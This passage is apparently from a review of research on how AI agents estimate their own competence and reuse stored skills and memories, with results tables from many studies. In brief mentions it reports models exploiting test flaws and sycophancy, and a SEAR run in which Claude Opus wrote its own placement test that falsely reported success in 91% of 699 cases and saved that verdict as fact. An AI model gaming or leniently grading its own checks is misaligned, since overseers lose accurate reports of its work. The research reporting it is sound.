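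Some models learned to be more careful. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the tasks, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. But most models accepted fewer tasks without getting much better at telling which ones they could solve. Their AUROC rose only slightly between the first and last offers, and for several smaller models it fell.

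An invented example shows how this can still raise profits. A model estimates its chance of success at 95%, 90%, 90% and 75% on four solvable tasks, and at 90%, 80%, 75% and 70% on four unsolvable ones. If it accepts everything above 50%, it takes all eight tasks and earns nothing. If it raises its threshold to 85% without changing how it ranks the tasks, it takes three solvable tasks and one unsolvable one, and earns $2.

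These models mostly learned from experience that they fail more often than they had assumed. This self-knowledge was worth money, but it applies to all tasks alike, and a competence model needs to distinguish between tasks. The models did not fully learn even this general lesson, since every one still predicted an average success rate above 50% after eight offers.

The experiment may underestimate what models can learn. Eight randomly chosen earlier tasks provide little evidence about which kinds of task cause trouble. A model also learns nothing about the tasks it declines, so a cautious model gets less new evidence. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve a task before making an estimate. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. On the other hand, tasks that every model solves should be unusually easy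 to tell apart from tasks that none can.

### Larger records and newer models

With a much larger record, models can do better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, describe a system called XConf that stores hundreds or thousands of a model's past attempts with their true results. Each time the model finishes a task, XConf does the following:

1. The model reflects on its solution and states how confident it is.
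2. The system finds the 50 past attempts that best match the current one in both the task and the stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded.
3. The model reads summaries of past attempts, names any mistake that keeps recurring, and states its confidence again.
4. The final estimate is the average of the success share and the new confidence.

A model might be 90% confident but have succeeded in only 30 of 50 similar cases, or 60%. If it then lowers its estimate to 70%, averaging that with the 60% success rate gives 65%.

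The researchers tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks. They compared XConf with the usual alternative, which is to have a model answer the same question ten times and measure how often the answers agree. XConf ranked attempts at least as well in 23 of 24 comparisons, with a tenth of the computation, and its estimates were much better calibrated. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest estimates raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points.

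This is consistent with the result from the nine paid tasks, because XConf uses far more evidence and makes its estimate after the attempt. That timing means it can help an agent decide whether to hand over its work but not whether to start. Its grades also come from tests, reference answers and the environments. If the model had graded its own attempts as leniently as the database agent did, the 50 similar cases would mostly support its overconfident estimates.

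Other evidence suggests that models rely heavily on such records when they estimate facts about themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. Removing clues about time from the transcripts increased the typical error fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1.

It is less clear that a model learns about itself from its record. Zhang and colleagues found that a different model's record usually worked almost as well as the model's own, except where the two models tended to make different mistakes. Much of the record is therefore about which tasks are hard for language models in general.

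*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviours including sycophancy and exploiting flaws in a test. The most advanced models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour no better than smaller models' did. When the advanced models predicted their own behaviour from the actual test questions, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

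## Whether stored skills are reused and whether they help

Even a library of correct, well-documented skills is useless if the agent never uses it. Researchers can measure four things about a skill:

- Storage: the skill passed its admission check and is in the library.
- Retrieval: the skill entered the agent's context during a later task.
- Following: the agent called the function or carried out the written steps.
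- Benefit: the agent did better than it would have done without the skill.

An agent can retrieve a skill and ignore it, or follow it and do no better than before. Measuring whether a skill helps requires comparing the agent's runs with and without it.

An agent with a skill library can have a higher success rate without reusing its skills. Such agents often make more model calls, get more feedback or make more attempts than the agents they are compared with, and any of these can raise the score. For example, an agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts, without learning anything.

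### Lemmas and functions used only once

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two mathematical systems whose developers had reported gains in accuracy.

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. One part of the system attempts the problems with lemmas (small proven results) from a shared library in its context. Another part works in parallel to prove new lemmas and make old ones more useful.

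The researchers counted a lemma as reused if it appeared in the solutions to at least two problems. They searched for exact copies, and then for the lemma's name alone, in case the model had reworded the rest. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the context when it solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. Searching by name found six lemmas that appeared in two.

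Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own databases, so no lemma could pass between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. They acknowledge that such a small set gives a library little chance to be useful.

The other system, TroVE, answers maths questions by writing Python programs. It writes 15 programs for each question and chooses an answer by majority vote. Five ignore the library, five create a new function for it, and five use a function already in it. After 3,201 questions, the libraries contained only 15 functions that TroVE had written. Correct solutions reused two of these, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, three times in total.

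When the researchers replaced TroVE's five programs that use the library with more programs of the other two kinds, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. This suggests that TroVE's gains came from voting among many answers. The questions may also have offered little to reuse, because they vary widely and Python's standard libraries already cover much of what they have in common.

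LEGO-Prover's developers had a reply to the low counts, having written that many skills can't be reused directly but are "very helpful as reference examples". Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this claim in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by measuring how closely proofs resembled lemmas. Their score is the share of a lemma's words and symbols that someone would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear in the proof, ignoring extra text in between. If a lemma has 20 words and symbols and the proof contains 17 of them in the same order, the score is 3/20, or 15%.

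Proofs resembled the lemmas in the model's context more closely than they resembled other lemmas from the same library, so the model borrowed from what it read. But when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled the solutions to two different problems, the lemmas from the context had no significant advantage. A typical lemma was useful for only one problem. The researchers also found no exact reuse in 273 successful proofs.

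They then compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library and prompts the model for a formal proof directly. One LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini.

| Base model and test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
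| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage with GPT-4o and o3-mini disappeared once both methods had the same budget, and it had no advantage with GPT-4o mini even before that adjustment. Its developers had reported at least 45.5% with an older model, and the researchers who ran this comparison couldn't explain why their own figure was so much lower.

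These results come from two systems running on models that are now old. They are good evidence that a reusable library didn't produce those systems' gains, but they don't show that agents can't build one.

### Robot programs that import old skills

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse with much stronger models and included the controls that earlier work lacked. Its agents write programs that make a simulated robot arm do tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. An agent has one or two hours per task, and a separate judge then runs the finished program from ten starting positions the agent has never seen.

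In one condition, the agent keeps a library of functions and written notes from task to task. In another, it starts each task with an empty library. In a third, it makes three short attempts with an empty library, using the same total time, and keeps the best. The library's full advantage over repeated short attempts then splits into two parts:

library − best of three = (no library − best of three) + (library − no library).

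On RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% with the best of three short attempts, 61.9% with one long session and 68.0% with a library. Of the 10.9 points between the lowest and highest scores, 4.8 came from the long session and 6.1 from the library. This calculation leaves out the time the agent spent on earlier tasks while building the library.

Unlike LEGO-Prover, Opus reused its skills often. In the first half of RoboLab, over three runs, its programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times. The other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Even so, finished programs together imported only 16% to 21% of a library's modules, partly because newer versions had replaced 96 to 133 skills in each run. Each of Opus's RoboLab libraries held more than 300 skills, and a typical program imported five.

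The next table shows how much the agents gained on RoboLab from a library they had built themselves.

| Model | No library | Own library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (first 58 tasks) | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Across the five sets of tasks, libraries added an average of 12 points where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without one. They added 3 points below that range and 1 point above it. Weak models saved little worth reusing, and strong models already succeeded at most tasks without a library.

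GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with its own library, which was mostly recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether the gripper was holding anything. It could use a good library written by another model, scoring 60.6% with Opus's and 55.7% with Kimi K3's.

Kimi K3's library took time to become useful. Over the first seven RoboLab tasks, the model scored 26 points lower with the library than without it. From the 28th task on, it scored 24 to 35 points higher. Researchers who stopped the experiment after ten tasks could have concluded that the library was harmful.

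Some skills also carried over between simulators. The agents had built their early libraries in MuJoCo, but RoboLab runs in Isaac Sim, which has different physics software and commands. About half of Opus's RoboLab programs and two fifths of Kimi K3's imported a skill written for MuJoCo, while the other three models made only three such imports in total. The skills that carried over controlled basic movements and grasps. For instance, 66 later programs imported a skill Opus had written for pinching the rim of a bowl wider than the gripper.

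Programs that imported one of these skills succeeded 17 to 36 points more often than programs that didn't. The skills may have suited easier tasks, so this difference doesn't show that they caused the success.

Part of the apparent benefit was also luck. Wang and colleagues examined 276 model-task pairs in which two runs without a library had failed every test. With a library, 32.5% of new runs had at least one success, but so did 22.5% of new runs without one. The library therefore accounts for only about a third of the successes seen with it.

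Import counts can miss a benefit too. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of household tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash imported library code in only 34% of its programs, yet its score rose from 57.5% without a library to 75.5% with one. The model could also read the library's notes. But programs with the most text copied from the notes scored lower than those with none, so copying doesn't explain the gain. The notes may have helped the model choose an approach, which a search for matching text wouldn't detect.

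Frequent reuse can also be harmful. In one run without an outside judge, Opus wrote its own test for whether it had placed an object correctly. The test reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Opus saved the test's verdict as a fact, which carried over into every later session. That run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup.

### Using proven routines to predict success

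One SEAR experiment bears on whether an agent's working skills can predict what it will be able to do. Opus practised in RoboLab scenes without knowing which tasks it would face. It gradually built a general program that interprets an instruction and calls shared routines for steps such as grasping and placing. Wang and colleagues saved the program at four points and tested each version on the same 44 tasks, including tasks in 12 scenes that Opus never explored.

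In those 12 scenes, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. With the last version, the success rate was 52% on tasks that needed only routines that had already worked elsewhere, and 1% on tasks that needed a routine that had never worked, such as taking an object out of a container.

A record of which routines have worked could therefore be a good predictor of whether an agent will succeed at an unfamiliar task, provided that someone can tell which routines the task requires. It would predict failure much better than success, since 52% is close to a coin flip. The evidence comes from 12 scenes in a single run, and the agent didn't make these predictions itself.

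### Skills shared between tasks in desktop software

In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) recorded which task each skill came from. Their agent operates ordinary desktop programs and repeats the same tasks over many rounds. In the image editor GIMP, it did 35 rounds of 26 tasks. After each round, another model could write, revise or delete skills, and the first skills became available in the sixth round.

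By the end, the GIMP library had 27 skills, and the agent had retrieved at least one in 82.4% of its attempts. Of its requests, 43.3% were for skills from other tasks, which is clear evidence of retrieval across tasks. The other 56.7% were for skills from the same task, so in those cases the library worked more like notes for a retry. The logs don't show whether the agent followed the skills it retrieved.

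Hu and colleagues measured the benefit of stored skills by running the same agent with a library that stayed empty. The table compares the two agents' average scores from the sixth round on. The last column gives the difference between their scores in the first five rounds, when neither had any skills.

| Program | With skills | Always empty | Difference | Difference in the first five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
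| GIMP | 80.2% | 74.4% | +5.7 | −4.0 |
| VLC (media player) | 64.0% | 45.4% | +18.6 | +4.7 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 63.9% | 52.0% | +11.8 | +9.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 74.7% | 62.3% | +12.4 | −6.7 |

The agent with skills did better in all four programs. But in Writer, most of the difference was there before the library had any skills. Each condition was run only once, and chance alone could produce a gap of 9 points, so the sizes of these gains are very uncertain. The tasks were also the same in every round, so the scores don't show whether the skills would help with new tasks.

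Revising a skill didn't always improve it. One GIMP skill, for adding a transparency channel, was edited repeatedly, but the agent completed the task the skill came from in only 2 of 35 rounds. The agent may have been unable to carry out the steps accurately on the screen, in which case rewording the skill wouldn't have helped.

### Packages from people and packages from the agent

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Each task comes with automatic tests of the result and skill packages chosen by the task's human contributor. The researchers ran every task three times with the packages and three times without, for each of 18 combinations of model and harness.

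The packages raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, agents had to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator. No attempt succeeded without the package, while 68.5% succeeded with it, because it explained where to find the filings and how to compare them.

The SkillsBench average overstates how much a typical package would help. Contributors had to show that their task was significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the packages made no measurable difference. The packages also came from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that well-matched expert instructions can help a lot, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

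For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own packages. One session received the task, a guide on how to write skills, and an instruction not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only those packages.

| Harness and model | No packages | Agent's own packages | Packages from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
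| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own packages lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The researchers examined a few runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked for the packages. This makes the drop harder to explain, since instructions an agent never reads shouldn't lower its success. With Claude Code, writing the package sometimes took effort away from the task.

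Some packages were also wrong. One contained an instruction to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, which threw the calculated mass off by a factor of a thousand. This example isn't clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well. The best self-written package succeeded because its author had access to the files that the next session would work on and listed the exact components to repair.

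The agents wrote all these packages before solving the task and without drawing on a record of past attempts, so the experiment tests whether a model can state a useful procedure in advance, not whether an agent can learn one from experience.

### Skills written before and after an attempt

In ContractSkill's experiments on VisualWebArena, skills drafted in advance hurt performance. The same skills helped once they had been repaired after failed runs, but the scoring favoured the repaired versions.

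In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite other people's skills without access to the correct result. The agent searched a large collection for five skills, tried the task, judged its own performance, and combined the useful parts of the five skills into new ones. A second method, used for comparison, improved each skill separately using invented practice tasks, without knowledge of the real task.

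Claude Opus 4.6 completed 57.7% of the 89 computing tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 without skills and 61.4% with the skills it had found. Improving those skills without knowledge of the task raised its success rate to 63.3%, and rewriting them after a trial attempt raised it to 65.5%. On SkillsBench, rewriting skills after a trial attempt raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi K2.5's from 33.5% to 26.7%.

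A trial attempt seems to help a model write better skills, at least when it starts with relevant material and can judge its own work. But the agent that used the rewritten skills was attempting the same task a second time, so part of the gain may be from the retry itself. A cleaner experiment would have the same model write skills before and after practising on one set of tasks, and test both versions on another set.

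### Finding the right skill among 34,000

In SkillsBench, an agent chooses from only a few packages, all meant for the task. Liu and colleagues point out that some packages nearly spell out the solution. For a task about floods, three packages supplied the source of the water-level data, the web address for the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days.

They therefore made the conditions gradually more realistic, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table shows the success rates.

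| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must load all the right packages | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The agent has the right packages and decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| The agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| The agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

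Claude's gain from skills shrank from 20 points to 3. The other two models ended up scoring slightly lower than they did without skills, although differences of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

Some of the loss came from the search. An embedding search with the task description as its query placed 47% of the right packages among the top five results. This share rose to 65.5% when Claude could write its own queries and inspect the results.

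Much of the loss came from Claude's choices about what to load. Even when given the right packages, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts. Adding irrelevant skills reduced this to 31% and lowered Claude's success rate from 51.2% to 43.5%.

Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one skill in 86% of attempts when it had the right packages, compared with 62% for Claude, but Kimi succeeded less often. Requiring it to load everything made almost no difference. Its main difficulty was probably applying the skills rather than choosing them.

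### Opening a skill and following it

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured choosing and following separately. Their benchmark has 177 tasks based on 79 real skills. The agent has to decide for itself whether to open a skill's file. The researchers then check the record of the attempt for three things:

- Trigger (g) is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't.
- Compliance (C) is the weighted share of the required steps that the agent carried out.
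- Boundary (B) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respected.

The overall score is g × (0.7C + 0.3B), where g is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 if it doesn't, C is the fraction of steps it carries out, and B is the fraction of prohibitions it respects. An agent that opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps and respects 80% of the prohibitions scores 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, but it would score 0 if it did the same things without opening the skill.

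GPT-5.5 in the Claude Code harness had the highest score of the eight models, 0.613. It opened the right skill in 97% of attempts there, but then carried out only 62.5% of the required steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the right skill in just 32% of attempts, but followed 59% of the steps when it did.

The harness made a large difference. In Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the right skill twice as often, while GPT-5.5 followed only 49% of the steps after opening it. Logs of skill use, like competence estimates, therefore apply to a particular combination of model and harness.

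Agents also carried out some of the required steps without reading them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average compliance in Claude Code was 0.439 over all attempts and 0.588 over the 32.4% in which it opened the skill. Its compliance in the remaining attempts must therefore have been

(0.439 − 0.324 × 0.588) / 0.676 = 0.37.

Han and colleagues tried to remove every requirement that a strong model would meet without the skill, yet the agent still met more than a third of the remaining requirements without it. So behaviour that matches a stored procedure is weak evidence that the agent used it. The overall score also excludes task completion, so it measures how well the agent followed the skill but not whether the skill helped.

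Each task in the benchmark falls within the scope of its skill. Boundary measures whether an agent avoids actions that the skill forbids, not whether it recognises when a skill doesn't apply. An agent that opened and followed every skill it was offered would get a perfect score on this benchmark, but could do badly with a large library in which most skills are irrelevant.

In SkillsBench, skill packages lowered the average success rate on 13 of 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of 54 runs, so some of these losses may be due to chance. But when Li and colleagues read the records of such runs, they found agents that had followed a complicated method from a package when a simpler one would have worked, or had abandoned a better approach of their own. The packages contained a procedure but no guidance on when not to use it.

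## How stored experience changes performance on unfamiliar tasks

A procedure without such guidance is most likely to hurt performance on a task unlike those it came from. The library has no entry for such a task, but the search still returns the closest entries, and the base model treats them as advice.

### How retrieved entries change behaviour

Without a store, the model chooses its next action a with probability π(a | c), where c is the task and the history so far. Adding a store changes this probability to π(a | c, m), where m is the retrieved entries. The weights stay the same, so the entries can only change how likely each action is. They make the agent more likely to repeat what it did on the most similar stored tasks. For example, an agent that would otherwise have searched an unfamiliar kitchen may go straight to the microwave because three retrieved records begin that way.

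Whether stored experience helps on average depends on how often the entries suit the task. In an invented example, a helpful entry raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and a misleading one lowers it by 25.

| New tasks | Helpful entries | Misleading entries | No effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly like the old ones | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.6 × 20 − 0.3 × 25 = +4.5 points |
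| Mostly unlike them | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 × 20 − 0.6 × 25 = −11 points |

The store is identical in both rows. A benchmark whose test tasks resemble its training tasks measures only the first.

Real results show the same mixture of gains and losses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes PRACTICE, a household robot agent that uses skill cards. Across 300 simulated episodes, the agent solved 58 with the cards that it had failed without them, but failed 32 that it had solved without them. The net gain was 26 episodes, or about 9 percentage points. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since an agent's results vary from run to run.

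*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent solved without memories but failed with them, and found three main causes for the failures. Some memories looked similar to the task but had a different structure, which led the agent to make false assumptions. Memories about checking one's work made the agent trust superficial tests. Sometimes the agent also applied a generally good practice when the task required something else.

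The most extreme case of stored experience hurting performance comes from *STRATA* (2026). In one family of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science, an agent without memory found the solution. An agent with memory retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100 with one base model and −80 with another.

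### Agents copy similar past cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this pull in three agents that store past tasks with their outputs. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about medical records (2,392 tasks), AgentDriver plans a car's path (2,000 tasks), and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a network (1,200 tasks). The agents mostly used GPT-4o mini as the base model and retrieved one to four past cases for each task.

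Xiong and colleagues found that the more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same past cases but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance immediately improved, so the agent had been reproducing errors from its memory. When the store accepted everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked, because new errors were stored too.

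The table shows success rates under different rules for what to store and delete. All versions started with the same 100 to 180 cases. The strict check compared each output with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The deletion rule removed a case once the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it had scored badly on average.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
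|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Add what passes the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Agents performed worse when they stored every new case than when they stored no new ones. Deleting stored cases helped all three agents when the strict check graded the results, but hurt two of them when a language model did the grading. An inaccurate judge can therefore hurt performance both by admitting bad cases and by later deleting good ones.

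Some of the deleted cases were correct but poor examples to learn from, because they resembled new tasks on which the agent's outputs didn't resemble the stored outputs. A stricter clean-up that also considered how often the agent used each case cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 cases to 248, and the agent's success rate was 42.9%.

Xiong and colleagues also sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups and presented one group after another, so the kind of task changed abruptly. With the strict check, performance stayed close to its level when the tasks were mixed. This is a mild test of unfamiliar tasks, because the driving agent's new tasks still involved driving.

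### Stored rules, stored trajectories or both

The next design choice is whether to store what happened, what the agent concluded from it, or both. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these options on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three base models. Each agent practised on training tasks for ten rounds. The researchers then froze its memory and tested the agent on other tasks from the same benchmark.

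They also tested a fourth option, called Anti-Persistence, which keeps trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent does one of four things:

- It reads past trajectories directly.
- It extracts patterns of action from successful ones.
- It writes a higher-level strategy based on successful ones.
- It writes warnings based on failed ones.

The harness discards anything the agent has written after the task. To choose among the four, it finds up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option the score

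r̂ + 0.5 √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of past tasks found, n is how many of them used this option, and r̂ is their average reward, with more weight for similar and recent ones. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose N is 10. An option used four times with an average reward of 0.75 scores 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13, while one used once with a reward of 0.2 scores 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, so the harness picks the first.

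| Memory | ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Average over all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 29.3% | 70.4% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 45.0% |
| Rules only | 42.7% | 84.7% | 49.0% |
| Rules and trajectories | 33.3% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Trajectories only | 41.6% | 84.4% | 53.5% |
| Rules rebuilt for each task | 54.7% | 96.0% | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with each kind of memory than with none, so the paper's title is a little misleading. But adding stored rules to stored trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, so more memory did make agents worse in that sense.

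ExpeL's results depend heavily on the base model. With Llama, it solved about a quarter as many ALFWorld tasks as the agent without memory, but with Qwen it beat the agent without memory by almost 18 points. Without memory, Llama was the weakest of the three models, and a weak model may write poor rules and apply good ones badly. ExpeL also did worse than the agent without memory with Llama on ScienceWorld and with a Gemma model on WebShop.

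Anti-Persistence differs from plain trajectory memory in several ways, so its 6-point lead doesn't show that discarding rules helps. A narrower test changed only whether the agent kept the rules it wrote. With Llama, discarding them raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. With Qwen, the gains were 3 and 7 points.

Other work supports using rules rather than trajectories. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review, cites evidence that raw trajectories can harm performance on new tasks where abstract lessons do not. According to *STRATA*, concrete procedures are both useful and dangerous because an agent can carry them out directly, while abstract advice is safer but weaker. These findings are compatible if the best format depends on how similar the new task is to the stored ones. Wang and colleagues' test tasks came from the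 same benchmarks as the training tasks, where a detailed example usually fits, but more of its details will be wrong on less similar tasks.

### How an error outlives its rule

Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of the mistake. In the earlier web form example, the agent has a rule because it wrongly attributed the effect of a click to a five-second wait.

1. The rule leads the agent to wait before every submission. It also clicks each time, so the runs succeed.
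2. The harness saves these runs as successful trajectories, all of which contain a wait.
3. A developer discovers that the rule is false and deletes it.
4. Later, a model reads the trajectories to look for good practice, finds a wait in every one, and writes the rule again.

Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They give the probability that it happens when a model writes a new rule as q × α × η, where q is the chance that the model reads a trajectory made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that this rule gets into the store. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the probability is 0.06 for each new rule. If the agent writes 20 rules and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one faulty rule returns this way is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%.

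A developer can lower q by removing the affected trajectories and lower η by improving the admission check. Deleting the original rule does not change the trajectories or any rules a model has already derived from them.

The evidence that real agents reproduce errors from their stored experience is still indirect. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty ones, but they describe this only as consistent with error reproduction. A model could also repeat a mistake without being influenced by the earlier rule. Discarding rules after each task doesn't fully solve the problem, because a temporary rule still influences the trajectory that the agent saves.

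### The utility problem

A growing library can also hurt performance, even if every entry is correct. Researchers found this in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that searched for a sequence of steps to reach a goal. After solving a problem, PRODIGY worked out why some choices had been good or bad and turned the explanation into a control rule for which branches of the search to follow or skip. It then had to compare all its rules with the current situation at every step, so it could become slower as it learned.

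Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the condition for a useful rule: over time, it has to save more than it costs to test whether the rule applies. If a rule applies in a fraction p of steps, saves s when it does, and costs c to test, its average value per step is

p × s − c.

A correct rule that takes 2 milliseconds to test at every step and saves 100 milliseconds in 1% of steps slows each step by an average of 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1 millisecond. A thousand such rules would add an average of one second per step. This slowdown became known as the utility problem. *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) described how PRODIGY estimated the time each rule took to test and the time it saved.

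PRODIGY's estimates of a rule's value were not always good enough. According to *COMPOSER*, a paper on a later learning system, the rules could make the planner up to ten times slower than before learning. The paper attributes this to two shortcuts in which PRODIGY estimated parts of a rule's value from a single example and assumed that rules don't affect each other. Many skill libraries today take the same shortcuts by admitting a skill after one successful run without ever testing it alongside the others.

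Language agents need little compute to search stored entries, but more to write them. In MUSE-Autoskill, Lin and colleagues found that a typical new skill took about 364,000 tokens to make and saved 139,000 each time the agent used it in place of human-written skills. The agent therefore had to use the skill about three times to save as many tokens as it took to make. Many skills, such as TroVE's functions, are never used that often.

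The most serious drawback is that the agent may choose the wrong entry, and a larger library gives it more chances to do so.

### A robot library that grows from 0 to 90 tasks

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens as a library grows. Its agents write and debug programs for robot arms. Each library entry describes what a failure looks like, how to fix it and when to apply the fix, sometimes with a code sketch.

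Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for ten longer tasks it hadn't practised, using libraries built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short tasks. Each longer task came in two altered versions, one with objects in new positions and one with the task itself changed. With each library, the agent wrote one program per version, without debugging, and each program was run from 50 starting layouts.

| Tasks behind the library | Average success | Moka pot on stove, new positions | Moka pot on stove, changed task | Soup and tomato sauce, changed task |
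|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 25 | 13.7% | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 50 | 21.5% | 84% | 68% | 2% |
| 90 | 30.5% | 100% | 26% | 70% |

The average rose at every step. However, when the library grew from 50 tasks to 90, success rose in only 7 of the 20 versions and fell in 8. The average still rose because the gains were larger than the losses. Success on the moka pot version with a changed task fell from 68% to 26%.

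Lu and colleagues warn that stale, redundant or misleading entries can hurt performance on individual tasks. But each single-task figure comes from one program, so a badly written program could cause the same drop. Luck seems to matter a lot, since success in the last column fell from 68% to 2% and then rose to 70%. The rise in the average is good evidence that the library helps, but the drop on the moka pot task is only weak evidence that a larger library does harm.

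A stronger model that can practise a new task needs less help from experience stored from earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 97.9% of trials on these long tasks when it could debug its programs. A library that helps with first attempts is therefore most useful where practising is difficult or impossible.

### Tasks further from the training ones

ASPIRE's long tasks combine the same kinds of movement used in its short tasks. Most other tests of transfer also keep an important feature of the original tasks. Voyager played the same game in its new world, ExpeL's two question sets both involved searching Wikipedia, and the SEAR skills that carried over between simulators were for basic movements and grasps.

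*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) moved an agent's memory between four quite different benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, memory from each of the other three benchmarks raised the success rate. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, memory from each of the others lowered it. Whether memory helped or hurt thus depended on where the agent used it, not on where it came from. This is a little surprising if transfer depends only on how similar the tasks are. Perhaps general advice about careful work helps with software problems, while AppWorld's tasks depend on details that memory from other benchmarks gets wrong, but the experiment didn't identify the cause.

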